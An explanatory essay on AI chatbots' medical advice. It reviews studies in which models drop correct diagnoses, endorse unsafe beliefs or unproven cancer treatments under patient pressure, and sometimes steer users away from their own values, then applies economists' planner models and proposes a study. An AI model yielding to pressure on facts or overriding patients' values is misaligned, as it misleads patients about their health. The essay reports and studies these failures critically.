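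Neither account shows what Riley first typed, so it is unclear whether the system gave him the idea or agreed with one he already had. Only agreeing with his existing idea would be sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to shift towards a user's stated view without new evidence. Experiments can isolate sycophancy because the researchers decide what the patient believes and what information the AI system has.

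### Diagnoses that change without new evidence

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and case reports. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A second AI system played the patient and insisted on a belief about the diagnosis for three turns, without adding any symptoms or test results. Some of the false beliefs were close to the right answer, some were about unrelated diseases, and some were about diseases that do not exist.

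The models ended up ranking the patient's false belief first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the right answer. For these close beliefs, the rates were lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%), the models in the free versions of two popular chatbots.

Those rates leave out the conversations in which a model switched from its first diagnosis to a third one that nobody had suggested. With close beliefs, GPT-5.6 Luna did this more often than it adopted the patient's belief.

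| | Leading diagnosis changed (close belief) | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B (Gemma with medical training) | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

In one control condition, the patient voiced mild doubt without naming a disease. This changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more often than three of the four styles of arguing for a particular belief. In the fourth style, the patient claimed to have a rare disease, a little like Riley, and complained of a long history of dismissal by doctors. This changed the leading diagnosis in 85.7% of conversations.

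### Why this is yielding

A model can be right to change its answer, because a patient's belief can be evidence. Suppose a model gives one disease a 70% chance and another 20%, and the patient believes she has the second. The model should switch to the second only if people who have it are more than 3.5 times as likely to hold that belief as people who have the first, since 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. Good reasoning could therefore justify some of the switches to close beliefs.

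A model has no justification for switching its diagnosis to a disease that does not exist, and a patient who merely expresses doubt gives it no reason to prefer a particular alternative. Yet when the patient disagreed without giving a reason, the models dropped even diagnoses they had given their highest confidence rating. MedGemma-27B dropped 1.9% of these after neutral follow-up questions and 26.7% after disagreement, while Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5% after disagreement.

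When the models were pressed with a close false belief, their accuracy on the exam cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. The loss in practice would probably be smaller, because real patients are sometimes right. But a model that gives way to almost any objection can't distinguish patients who know something relevant from those who don't. The principled arguments for deference don't justify giving way here either, because they concern a patient's values and attitude to risk, which don't determine which disease she has.

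Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose a way to separate yielding from reasonable updating when the answer is a probability. They ask a model for its estimate three times: with no opinion, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. If the estimate moves more when the opinion comes from the user, they count the extra movement as sycophancy, because only the source of the opinion has changed. They found such movement in three kinds of task, including predicting how a conversation would end, but none of the tasks were medical.

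Suppose a chatbot put Ruth's risk at 20% when given no opinion, at 17% when told that a stranger thought it was 5%, and at 9% when Ruth said she thought so herself. By this method, three points would be a response to evidence and eight would be yielding, and those eight would be enough to reverse the recommendation. But Ruth knows more about her own health than a stranger does, so her opinion deserves more weight. A fairer test would compare her message with one from a doctor who writes, "My patient thinks her risk is 5%." The evidence would then be the same, but the chatbot would be answering the doctor instead of Ruth.

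### What makes models give in

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five publicly downloadable models, using 500 health questions. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In the latter case, the rate was 9.01% for users who claimed to be physicians and 5.05% for laypeople. These rates are far lower than those for diagnoses, probably in part because many of the questions had settled factual answers.

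Citing several made-up sources in the opening question raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. In the later challenges, the models devoted more of their written reasoning to assessing the user's evidence. The researchers suggest that a model examines a source more closely when it does not have to answer the question at the same time.

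Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, applied three turns of pressure to nine older models. The type of pressure made a great difference to GPT-4o:

| Type of pressure | Correct answers that GPT-4o had abandoned by the third turn |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| Warnings that a different answer was safer | 58.1% |
| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
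| Contradiction by a senior doctor | 96.2% |

A model's medical knowledge did not predict whether it would keep its correct answers under pressure. One model answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at first but kept only 41.5% of those answers, while another started at 93.8% and kept 92.2%. Special training almost eliminated these changes. A model that never changed its answers would be a poor adviser too, so the study also tested whether models could correct their own errors when given valid evidence.

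*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses conversations closer to Ruth's, because many of the simulated users want to avoid medical care. Across 20 models, the share of replies that agreed with an unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the user appealed to personal experience, and reached 75.7% by the fifth message. Personal experience can be evidence, but it should not have changed the advice here, because the beliefs contradicted clear medical consensus. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing with unsafe beliefs in 21.9% of its replies. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the overall rate from 58.0% to 43.9%.

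*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that promoted unproven cancer treatments or doubted standard ones. The models responded unsafely in 14.4% of these conversations, compared with 5.1% when the user's views matched the evidence. Sending five messages in one conversation produced fewer unsafe results than sending the same five separately (5.2% compared with 14.7%), so a longer conversation is not always riskier. Within one conversation, a model can refer back to its earlier warnings and correct a user who thanks it for advice it never gave. In most of the unsafe conversations, the model wrote promotional text at the user's request. Few patients would ask for this, so these rates are a poor guide to how often patients receive dangerous advice.

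Larger models generally resist pressure better. However, *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in during a test based on ten health records. None of these studies tested the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

### False beliefs and legitimate preferences

An adviser should correct a false belief but respect a preference. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can tell the two apart. The researchers wrote 450 cases in which someone asks for advice on behalf of an elderly parent, a child or an animal. Some of these caregivers appealed to their values or to practical limits, some asked for a clinically worse option, and some did both. The table shows how often models that first gave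 appropriate advice switched to inappropriate advice within five turns.

| | Neutral questions | Concerns only | Request for the worse option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |

Concerns such as values and practical limits had little effect by themselves, but asking for the worse option had a large effect. For every model, the effect was largest when the request was combined with practical limits, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 65.2%. Some of these changes may have been sensible. If a daughter cannot lift her father, a second-best plan that she can carry out may be better for him than the best plan if she can't.

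The automatic scoring probably exaggerates the problem. In a subset of conversations, a request for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 46.7 percentage points according to the automatic scoring, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees who reviewed the same conversations.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the firmest model in the diagnosis experiment but gave way far more often in this one. In one conversation it offered an acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who did not need it, while still objecting on clinical grounds. A model can therefore give in on what to do without changing its assessment of the facts. That is the right response when Ruth asks for help with a message refusing her own treatment, but not when a parent asks for a drug that a baby should not have.

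The models' responses seemed to depend little on whose preference they were following. In the cases about older people, a request for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from an adult child. When an adult child made the request, the models asked about the patient's own wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6% of their first inappropriate replies and 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

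Mishra and colleagues did not compare how models respond to the same request when it rests on a false belief and when it rests on a preference, so their results can't show whether models treat the two differently. Ruth's case could be used to test this. In one message she would refuse the drug because she thinks her risk is 5%, and in another because the side effects would spoil her work. A good adviser would correct her risk estimate in the first message and accept her refusal in the second. A sycophantic adviser would agree with both messages, and an overbearing one would argue with both.

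### The lack of tests on risk

Most of these experiments test whether a model keeps a diagnosis or a piece of advice. Ruth's question is about a probability, which can shift without changing the recommendation. If her chatbot lowered its estimate from 20% to 12% because she objected, it would have yielded to her but would still recommend the drug. The same shift would change the advice for a woman whose threshold is 15%. A test for this would need to record the estimate before and after the objection, and the patient's threshold.

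The closest medical evidence comes from 45 of Ping and colleagues' questions, which were about how common diseases are and who is at risk. The models gave in on 16.6% of trials with these questions, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of question. The rate was still 13.7% when the model's instructions included the correct answer. This suggests that models are especially likely to give in on questions about risk, although how many people have a disease is a different question from how likely a particular patient is to get it.

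A chatbot could also keep the number the same but change how it describes it to fit the patient's belief. It might tell a worried patient that 20% is "substantial" and tell Ruth that it is "fairly low". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* notes that people vary widely in how they interpret such descriptions. A test that checked only the percentage would miss this change in wording.

### Steering users and deciding for them

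An adviser can fail in the opposite way by overriding what the patient wants. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives. Three of these bear directly on Ruth's case:

| Behaviour | Average score | Some developers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false statement unprompted | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% (highest) |
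| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5% (highest), xAI 17.8% (lowest) |
| Not steering the user away from her own values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2% (highest), Anthropic 25.1% (lowest) |

xAI's models were the best at correcting errors and the worst at leaving decisions to users. Anthropic's were the best at leaving decisions to users but the most likely to argue with their values. The models therefore don't fit on a single scale from submissive to domineering, and a developer that reduced sycophancy would still have to check separately that its model respected what patients care about.

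The tests of values used deliberately strange preferences, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicted with ordinary benefits such as money. A model might argue against such preferences and still respect Ruth's wish to avoid side effects. The decision scores also reflect a particular view of good advice, because the typical reply hesitated to decide for the user but lost points for ending with a recommendation. Many patients want a recommendation, and giving one still leaves the choice to them.

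Asking questions helps an adviser avoid both failures because the answers can show whether a refusal rests on a belief or a value. Models scored only 24.2% on average for asking clarifying questions, but four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025 for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 5% of conversations on health and wellness had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Across all subjects, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. The ratings measure potential for harm, and a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

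Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. The next most common problem was false precision, such as giving an exact figure for something nobody can know. A chatbot that invented a precise risk for Ruth would be making this second mistake even if it disagreed with her.

Sharma and colleagues also worry about users who have Claude write personal messages and then send them unchanged. Ruth's request for help with a message to her doctor could be one of these cases. The danger is smaller if she has already made the decision and the message gives her own reasons.

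### Developers' rules and users' approval

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts, respecting users' freedom and behaving safely. In a summary of an earlier revision, OpenAI listed factual accuracy among its basic standards and committed to balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that OpenAI also intended this revision to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and expected models to search for the truth with users.

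These principles are compatible in Ruth's case, because the chatbot can tell her the calculated risk and still help her refuse the drug. They are harder to apply when the facts are uncertain, because a general commitment to accuracy does not determine how much her belief should change the estimate.

Developers can build such rules into a model by training it on examples generated from them. But Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback remains central to training, and it can reward the wrong behaviour. Among conversations that Claude users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A patient may likewise prefer a chatbot that agrees her risk is low, and she may not find out for years whether that was true.

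## What the planner would need to know, and how to choose without it

A developer can learn from users' ratings which answers patients liked, but not which answers left them better off. To learn that, the developer would need the quantities Manski and Sheshinski use to compare mandates with delegation: patients' risks given both x and the private facts z, how common each private fact is, patients' utilities, and the choice probability q, which depends on how many patients' beliefs fall on the correct side of the threshold.

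| Quantity | In the example of 100 patients | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk given x and z | 5% and 25% | Medical records, combined with what patients report about themselves | Records alone give only the 9% average |
| How common each private fact is | 80 low-risk patients, 20 high-risk | A survey, or the chatbot's own questions | Patients may not know the fact or want to share it |
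| Utilities | Side effects cost 2 points, and the drug saves 20 in illness | Trials for the drug's effects, conversation for how much a patient minds them | Answers about imagined outcomes may be unreliable |
| Beliefs around the threshold | Not fixed | A survey or conversation that asks for a percentage | The planner needs separate answers from low-risk and high-risk patients |

Trials measure how well a drug works and what harm it does, but not how patients value those outcomes. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that economists usually get those values by asking other people about hypothetical illnesses. Combining the two sources works only if how much people mind an outcome is unrelated to their chance of having it. That assumption fails if, for example, women who are more prone to side effects also mind them more.

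Beliefs are easier to collect. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reviews surveys that ask people for probabilities and finds that most people are willing and able to answer. Their accuracy varies with the subject. American workers in 1994 put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15% (men) and 21% (women), close to the 18% of a similar sample who later reported being out of work. But they put their chance of a burglary at about 16%, when only 3% to 5% reported one. Teenagers aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20% on average, against a historical rate of 0.4%. A planner therefore can't assume that people who judge one risk well will judge another well.

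Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range. Someone who says "50%" because she has no idea could then say "0 to 100%". If Ruth answered "2 to 8%", her whole range would be below her 10% threshold. If she answered "2 to 30%", she would be unsure which treatment suits her, and the adviser would have more reason to offer evidence.

### Enough to rank the policies

A planner does not need exact values for all of this. It needs only enough to tell which policy leaves patients better off. Write h for the share of high-risk patients, b for the points each of them gains from the drug, and c for the points each low-risk patient loses by taking it. Delegation does better than surveillance for everyone when

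q > (1 − h)c ÷ [(1 − h)c + hb]

With h = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, the break-even point for q is 0.57, as before. If the planner knows only that between 15% and 25% of patients are high-risk, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65. The planner should still delegate if q is above 0.65 and choose surveillance if q is below 0.50. Between those values it can't tell which policy is better, but a wrong choice would lose at most about 0.2 points per patient.

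### What a choice reveals

To estimate q, the planner has to know which choices were mistakes. Records of choices don't show this, because a refusal based on a mistaken belief looks the same as one based on the patient's values.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would fit more than one explanation. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) considers such problems a deeper source of uncertainty than small samples.

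The same problem arises in the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, each either selfish or fair and holding one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two selfish ones who do so only because they expect the other player to reject low offers.

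Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations. Manski finds this implausible, because ordinary people trying to learn a probability face the same difficulties as researchers, who often fail. In medicine, the assumption would lead a planner to mistake the effects of a patient's false beliefs for her values. The drug's net benefit to Ruth is 20 points times her risk, minus the burden of side effects. A planner who assumed that she believed the 20% figure would infer from her refusal that this burden was at least 4 points, when it is really 2.

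Asking patients for their beliefs before they choose removes much of this ambiguity. A woman who thinks her risk is 5% will refuse if she finds the side effects worse than 1 extra percentage point of risk, and a woman who thinks it is 20% will refuse if she finds them worse than 4. So if 70% of women who think their risk is 5% refuse, and 30% of those who think it is 20% do, then about 70% of women find the side effects worse than 1 point of risk and about 30% find them worse than 4. This works even if patients' beliefs are inaccurate, as long as they report them sincerely.

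The calculation also assumes that women with different beliefs mind side effects equally. They might not, because a woman who dreads the drug may persuade herself that she doesn't need it. Manski acknowledges that some untestable assumption about preferences always remains. He describes an early study by the economist Delavande, who asked young women in Chicago how effective they expected different contraceptives to be and what side effects they would have. She then combined their answers with the methods they chose. A chatbot could collect similar data about Ruth's drug, and could also ask each woman directly how much the side effects would matter to her.

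### What trials leave open

A randomised trial avoids the problem of interpreting choices because the researchers assign the treatments. For the same reason, it shows little about what happens when patients choose. If treatment A succeeds for 70% of patients and B for 60%, the success rate under delegation could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, not just between 60% and 70%.

The range is so wide because a trial does not show how many patients would do well whichever treatment they got. Since 70% and 60% add up to 130%, at least 30% of patients must be in this group. If exactly 30% are, another 40% do well only on A and the remaining 30% only on B. Every patient then has a treatment that works, so perfect choices give 100% success, while the worst possible choices give 30%. Manski and Sheshinski state the general result, which Manski published in 1997. If C is the sum of the two success rates,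 the success rate under delegation lies between max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1).

The range is widest when C is close to 1. When both treatments nearly always work, or nearly always fail, patients' choices matter much less. For example, if the treatments have success rates of 95% and 90%, delegation gives a success rate of at least 85%.

In an earlier version of this work, Manski (1993), in *What Do Controlled Experiments Reveal about Outcomes When Treatments Vary?*, applied the formula to the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment that gave young children intensive educational help. By the age of 19, 67% of those who received the help had graduated from high school, compared with 49% of a control group. If some children received it and others did not, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. He then showed how further assumptions narrow the range. The same methods give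 these results for the two treatments:

| What else the planner knows or assumes | Success under delegation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30–100% |
| Half of the patients choose B | 30–100% |
| One patient in ten chooses B | 60–80% |
| Whether A works for a patient is unrelated to whether B does | 42–88% |
| B never works for a patient whom A fails | 60–70% |
| Patients' choices are unrelated to which treatment would work | 60–70% |
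| Every patient chooses a treatment that works, if there is one | 70–100% |

The planner can easily count how many patients choose B, but the count helps only when nearly all patients choose the same treatment. The last two rows depend on assumptions about how well patients choose, which is what the planner wanted to find out. From the same trial, someone who trusts patients to choose well can conclude that delegation does at least as well as either mandate, while someone who thinks they choose blindly can conclude that it never does better than A. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

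### How advice changes what the planner measured

An adviser has the further problem that its advice can change the beliefs that determine q. Manski and Sheshinski quote the economists Farhi and Gabaix, who call this a form of the Lucas critique, the argument that patterns of behaviour measured under one policy may not last under another.

Take the group of 100 again. Suppose that the 20 high-risk patients all believe their risk is 16%, 40 of the low-risk patients believe theirs is 14%, and the other 40 believe theirs is 4%. The chatbot tells everyone that the calculated risk is 9%, and each patient moves some of the way from her own belief to that figure. Those who started at 4% choose surveillance in every case, but the others may change their minds:

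| How far patients move towards 9% | Low-risk patients who believed 14% | High-risk patients who believed 16% | All patients choosing correctly | Gain over the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14%, drug (wrong) | 16%, drug (correct) | 60% | +0.2 |
| Half of the way | 11.5%, drug (wrong) | 12.5%, drug (correct) | 60% | +0.2 |
| 82% of the way | 9.9%, surveillance (correct) | 10.3%, drug (correct) | 100% | +0.6 |
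| All of the way | 9%, surveillance (correct) | 9%, surveillance (wrong) | 80% | 0 |

A survey taken before the advice would find 60% of patients on the correct side in all four cases. To predict the advice's effect, the planner also needs to know how much weight patients will give it. A small difference in that weight can determine whether the advice achieves everything possible or nothing.

Manski writes that little is known about how people form expectations. Psychologists have tested how people revise probabilities in textbook-style statistics exercises, but he finds the results hard to apply to real life, where information comes from news reports, official announcements and personal experience. He suggests that economists may have to hold long, loosely structured "conversations" with small groups of people. A chatbot can hold such conversations with far more people than a research team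 could. But its questions may change what patients believe, and if it tends to yield to them, its own estimate will change too. The planner therefore has to measure q after patients receive the advice, and measure it again whenever the advice changes.

### Choosing without knowing q

A planner may have to decide without this information. Suppose it knows the risks and utilities of the 100 patients, but only that q is between 0.4 and 0.9. Compared with surveillance for everyone, delegation changes the average outcome by 1.4q − 0.8 points per patient, which ranges from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.46. No policy is best at every value of q. Manski describes three reasonable ways to choose.

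The planner could maximise subjective expected welfare by giving each possible value of q a probability and picking the policy with the highest average welfare. Here only the average value of q matters. If the planner considers every value from 0.4 to 0.9 equally likely, the average is 0.65 and delegation gains 0.11 points. If it expects q to be about 0.5, delegation loses 0.1 points and the mandate is better.

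A planner who doesn't trust any such probabilities could use the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Surveillance gives 95.5 points whatever q is, whereas delegation could give as few as 95.26, so the planner would mandate surveillance. The rule gives no weight to the 0.46 points that patients might have gained under delegation.

Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. The planner works out the most that each policy could fall short of the other, and picks the policy with the smaller maximum shortfall. This is 0.24 for delegation, when q is 0.4, and 0.46 for the mandate, when q is 0.9, so the planner should delegate.

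If the planner can treat patients differently, it can lower its maximum regret further by delegating to a randomly chosen share d of them. Its regret is then 0.24d if q is 0.4 and 0.46(1 − d) if q is 0.9. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at d = 0.46 ÷ 0.70, or about 66%.

| Policy | Gain if q = 0.4 | Gain if q = 0.9 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
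| Delegation to everyone | −0.24 | +0.46 | 0.24 |
| Delegation to 66%, surveillance for the rest | −0.16 | +0.30 | 0.16 |

Manski favours minimax regret because a policy with a small worst regret is close to the best available whatever the truth is. But the rule depends only on the ends of the range, however unlikely they are. If the range for q were 0.3 to 0.8 instead, the worst regrets would be 0.38 for delegation and 0.32 for the mandate, and the planner should choose the mandate or delegate to only 46% of patients.

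The answer also depends on what each policy is compared with. If the comparison is with perfect choices by every patient, the mandate's regret is always 0.6 and delegation's could reach 0.84, which reverses the ranking. Manski instead compares each policy with the best one the planner could adopt. That seems right here, because no planner can make patients choose perfectly. But a planner that could buy a decisive test for everyone would have to include that option in the comparison.

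If a chatbot can only recommend surveillance, and the same fraction of low-risk and high-risk patients follows the recommendation, all the regrets shrink by the same proportion, so the best split is still 66%. The chatbot would give about two-thirds of patients information without a recommendation, and the rest both information and a recommendation of surveillance.

### Whether splitting is acceptable

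In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) uses an invented plague, x-pox, to argue for splitting a population between treatments. One of two treatments saves everyone who takes it and the other saves nobody, but doctors don't know which is which. They think there is a 70% chance that treatment b works. Giving b to everyone saves the most people on average, but carries a 30% chance that humanity dies out. Giving b to 70% of people and a to the rest guarantees that at least 30% survive.

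Each person can take only one treatment, so nobody can spread this risk alone. People choosing individually would all take b, so only a planner can arrange the split. A planner who wants to maximise the expected number of survivors will give b to everyone, but one who considers extinction far worse than losing most of humanity will split.

The stakes in Ruth's decision are far lower, and a planner who cares only about average welfare and has definite probabilities for q gains nothing by splitting. The argument is stronger for a developer than for a doctor, because a developer that gives millions of people the same advice repeats any mistake with all of them.

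Splitting also produces evidence. Because patients are assigned to policies at random, the planner can compare the results and adjust the shares. If early results narrowed q to between 0.5 and 0.8, the best share under delegation would rise from 66% to 76%. If q turned out to be at least 0.6, the planner should delegate to everyone. Manski calls this process adaptive diversification and thinks it would suit centralised systems such as Britain's National Health Service. In his version, the planner applies minimax regret afresh to each new group of patients, so today's patients don't have to accept a worse policy for the sake of later ones.

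Manski reports that people readily accept diversification in investment but find it controversial when treating people, because it seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different ones. That may not satisfy a woman who asked for advice about her own case and learns that the chatbot assigned recommendations by lottery, giving her neighbour, who has the same reading and history, one that it withheld from her.

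Clinical trials face the same objection, and researchers answer it by asking participants for consent. A developer could do the same by telling patients that it does not yet know which kind of advice works better and letting them decline to take part. Splitting patients between kinds of advice is easier to defend if they have consented, and if only the form of the advice differs. Randomly deciding who may refuse a treatment would violate the right to refuse that every patient with capacity already has.

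### Planners' own limits

Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should treat the planner as boundedly rational, like the patients. They think planners rarely know enough to find the best paternalistic policy, and they criticise colleagues for analysing policy with "incredible certitude", meaning confident conclusions from assumptions few would believe. Manski attributes this habit partly to incentives, since scientists win recognition for strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations. A company selling medical advice has similar incentives.

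Other economists are more hopeful. Stefano DellaVigna, in a 2018 review that Manski and Sheshinski discuss, recommends building models that specify what people want and how they err, then estimating both from data. He accepts that the results are "only as good as the joint set of assumptions" behind them, but considers such models a good basis for policy. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, also argue that theory and evidence together can produce prescriptions that hold under a range of assumptions.

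Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck show both the promise and the difficulty of this approach in their study of default options, such as the pension contribution a worker makes unless she asks for another. In their model, workers act as if leaving the default were a burden. Part of that burden is real, and the rest is a mistake that should not count when judging their welfare. The best default depends on the size of each part. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that separating the two is a central challenge for the field, but they still applied the model to American workplace pensions.

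An optimist of this kind might estimate q at 0.65 and delegate. A planner using minimax regret over a range of 0.4 to 0.9 would also delegate if it could not split. However, a planner who is sure that q is 0.65 has no reason to investigate further. If every value in the range is equally likely, learning q before choosing would be worth an average of about 0.04 points per patient, or roughly 40,000 points for a million patients. Direct evidence on beliefs would also narrow the disagreement between the two camps by replacing one of the assumptions they argue about.

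### A study that would supply the missing quantities

No trial described so far has measured patients' beliefs and values, varied an AI system's advice at random, and followed both the choices and the illnesses. A study could do all of this for women with readings like Ruth's, with their consent and their doctors' involvement:

1. Before showing any calculated risk, the chatbot asks each woman for her own chance of the disease, as a percentage or a range, and her reasons for it. It also asks about facts that the tool leaves out.
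2. It describes the side effects and the illness, and asks how high her risk would have to be for her to want the drug. This gives a direct estimate of her threshold.
3. The researchers assign her at random to one of four kinds of advice: general information about the disease, the calculated risk, the calculated risk with a recommendation, or an estimate that also takes her answers into account.
4. The chatbot asks for her belief again straight afterwards and a few weeks later. Prescription records show what she chose.
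5. The researchers follow her health for ten years, and ask how any side effects or illness have affected her life.

The random assignment would show which advice leaves women better off on average, even if nobody learned why each woman made her choice. The questions about beliefs and values would help explain the result, and the planner needs that explanation to predict the effect of advice the study didn't test. The questions would also show which refusals rested on beliefs that the later illnesses contradicted.

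Ruth's drug suits such a study because it doesn't change how often the women who take it fall ill, so the researchers can compare every woman's belief with what happened. If the drug prevented disease, they could not observe how many of the women who took it would have fallen ill without it.

The study would have to be large. Suppose women with a calculated risk of 20% who say "about 5%" really have a risk of 8%. The researchers would need about 1,000 women who gave that answer to be reasonably sure their risk was below Ruth's threshold of 10%. Volunteers may also differ from the people who usually ask a chatbot about their health, so the results might not apply to those people.

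The developer would have replaced the chatbot many times during the ten years before the last results arrived. The findings about the effect of advice might therefore be out of date, but those about beliefs and illness would probably stay useful, since they concern how well women judge their own risk. The developer could repeat the first four steps with each new system, which would take only weeks, and combine the new results with the long record of who fell ill.
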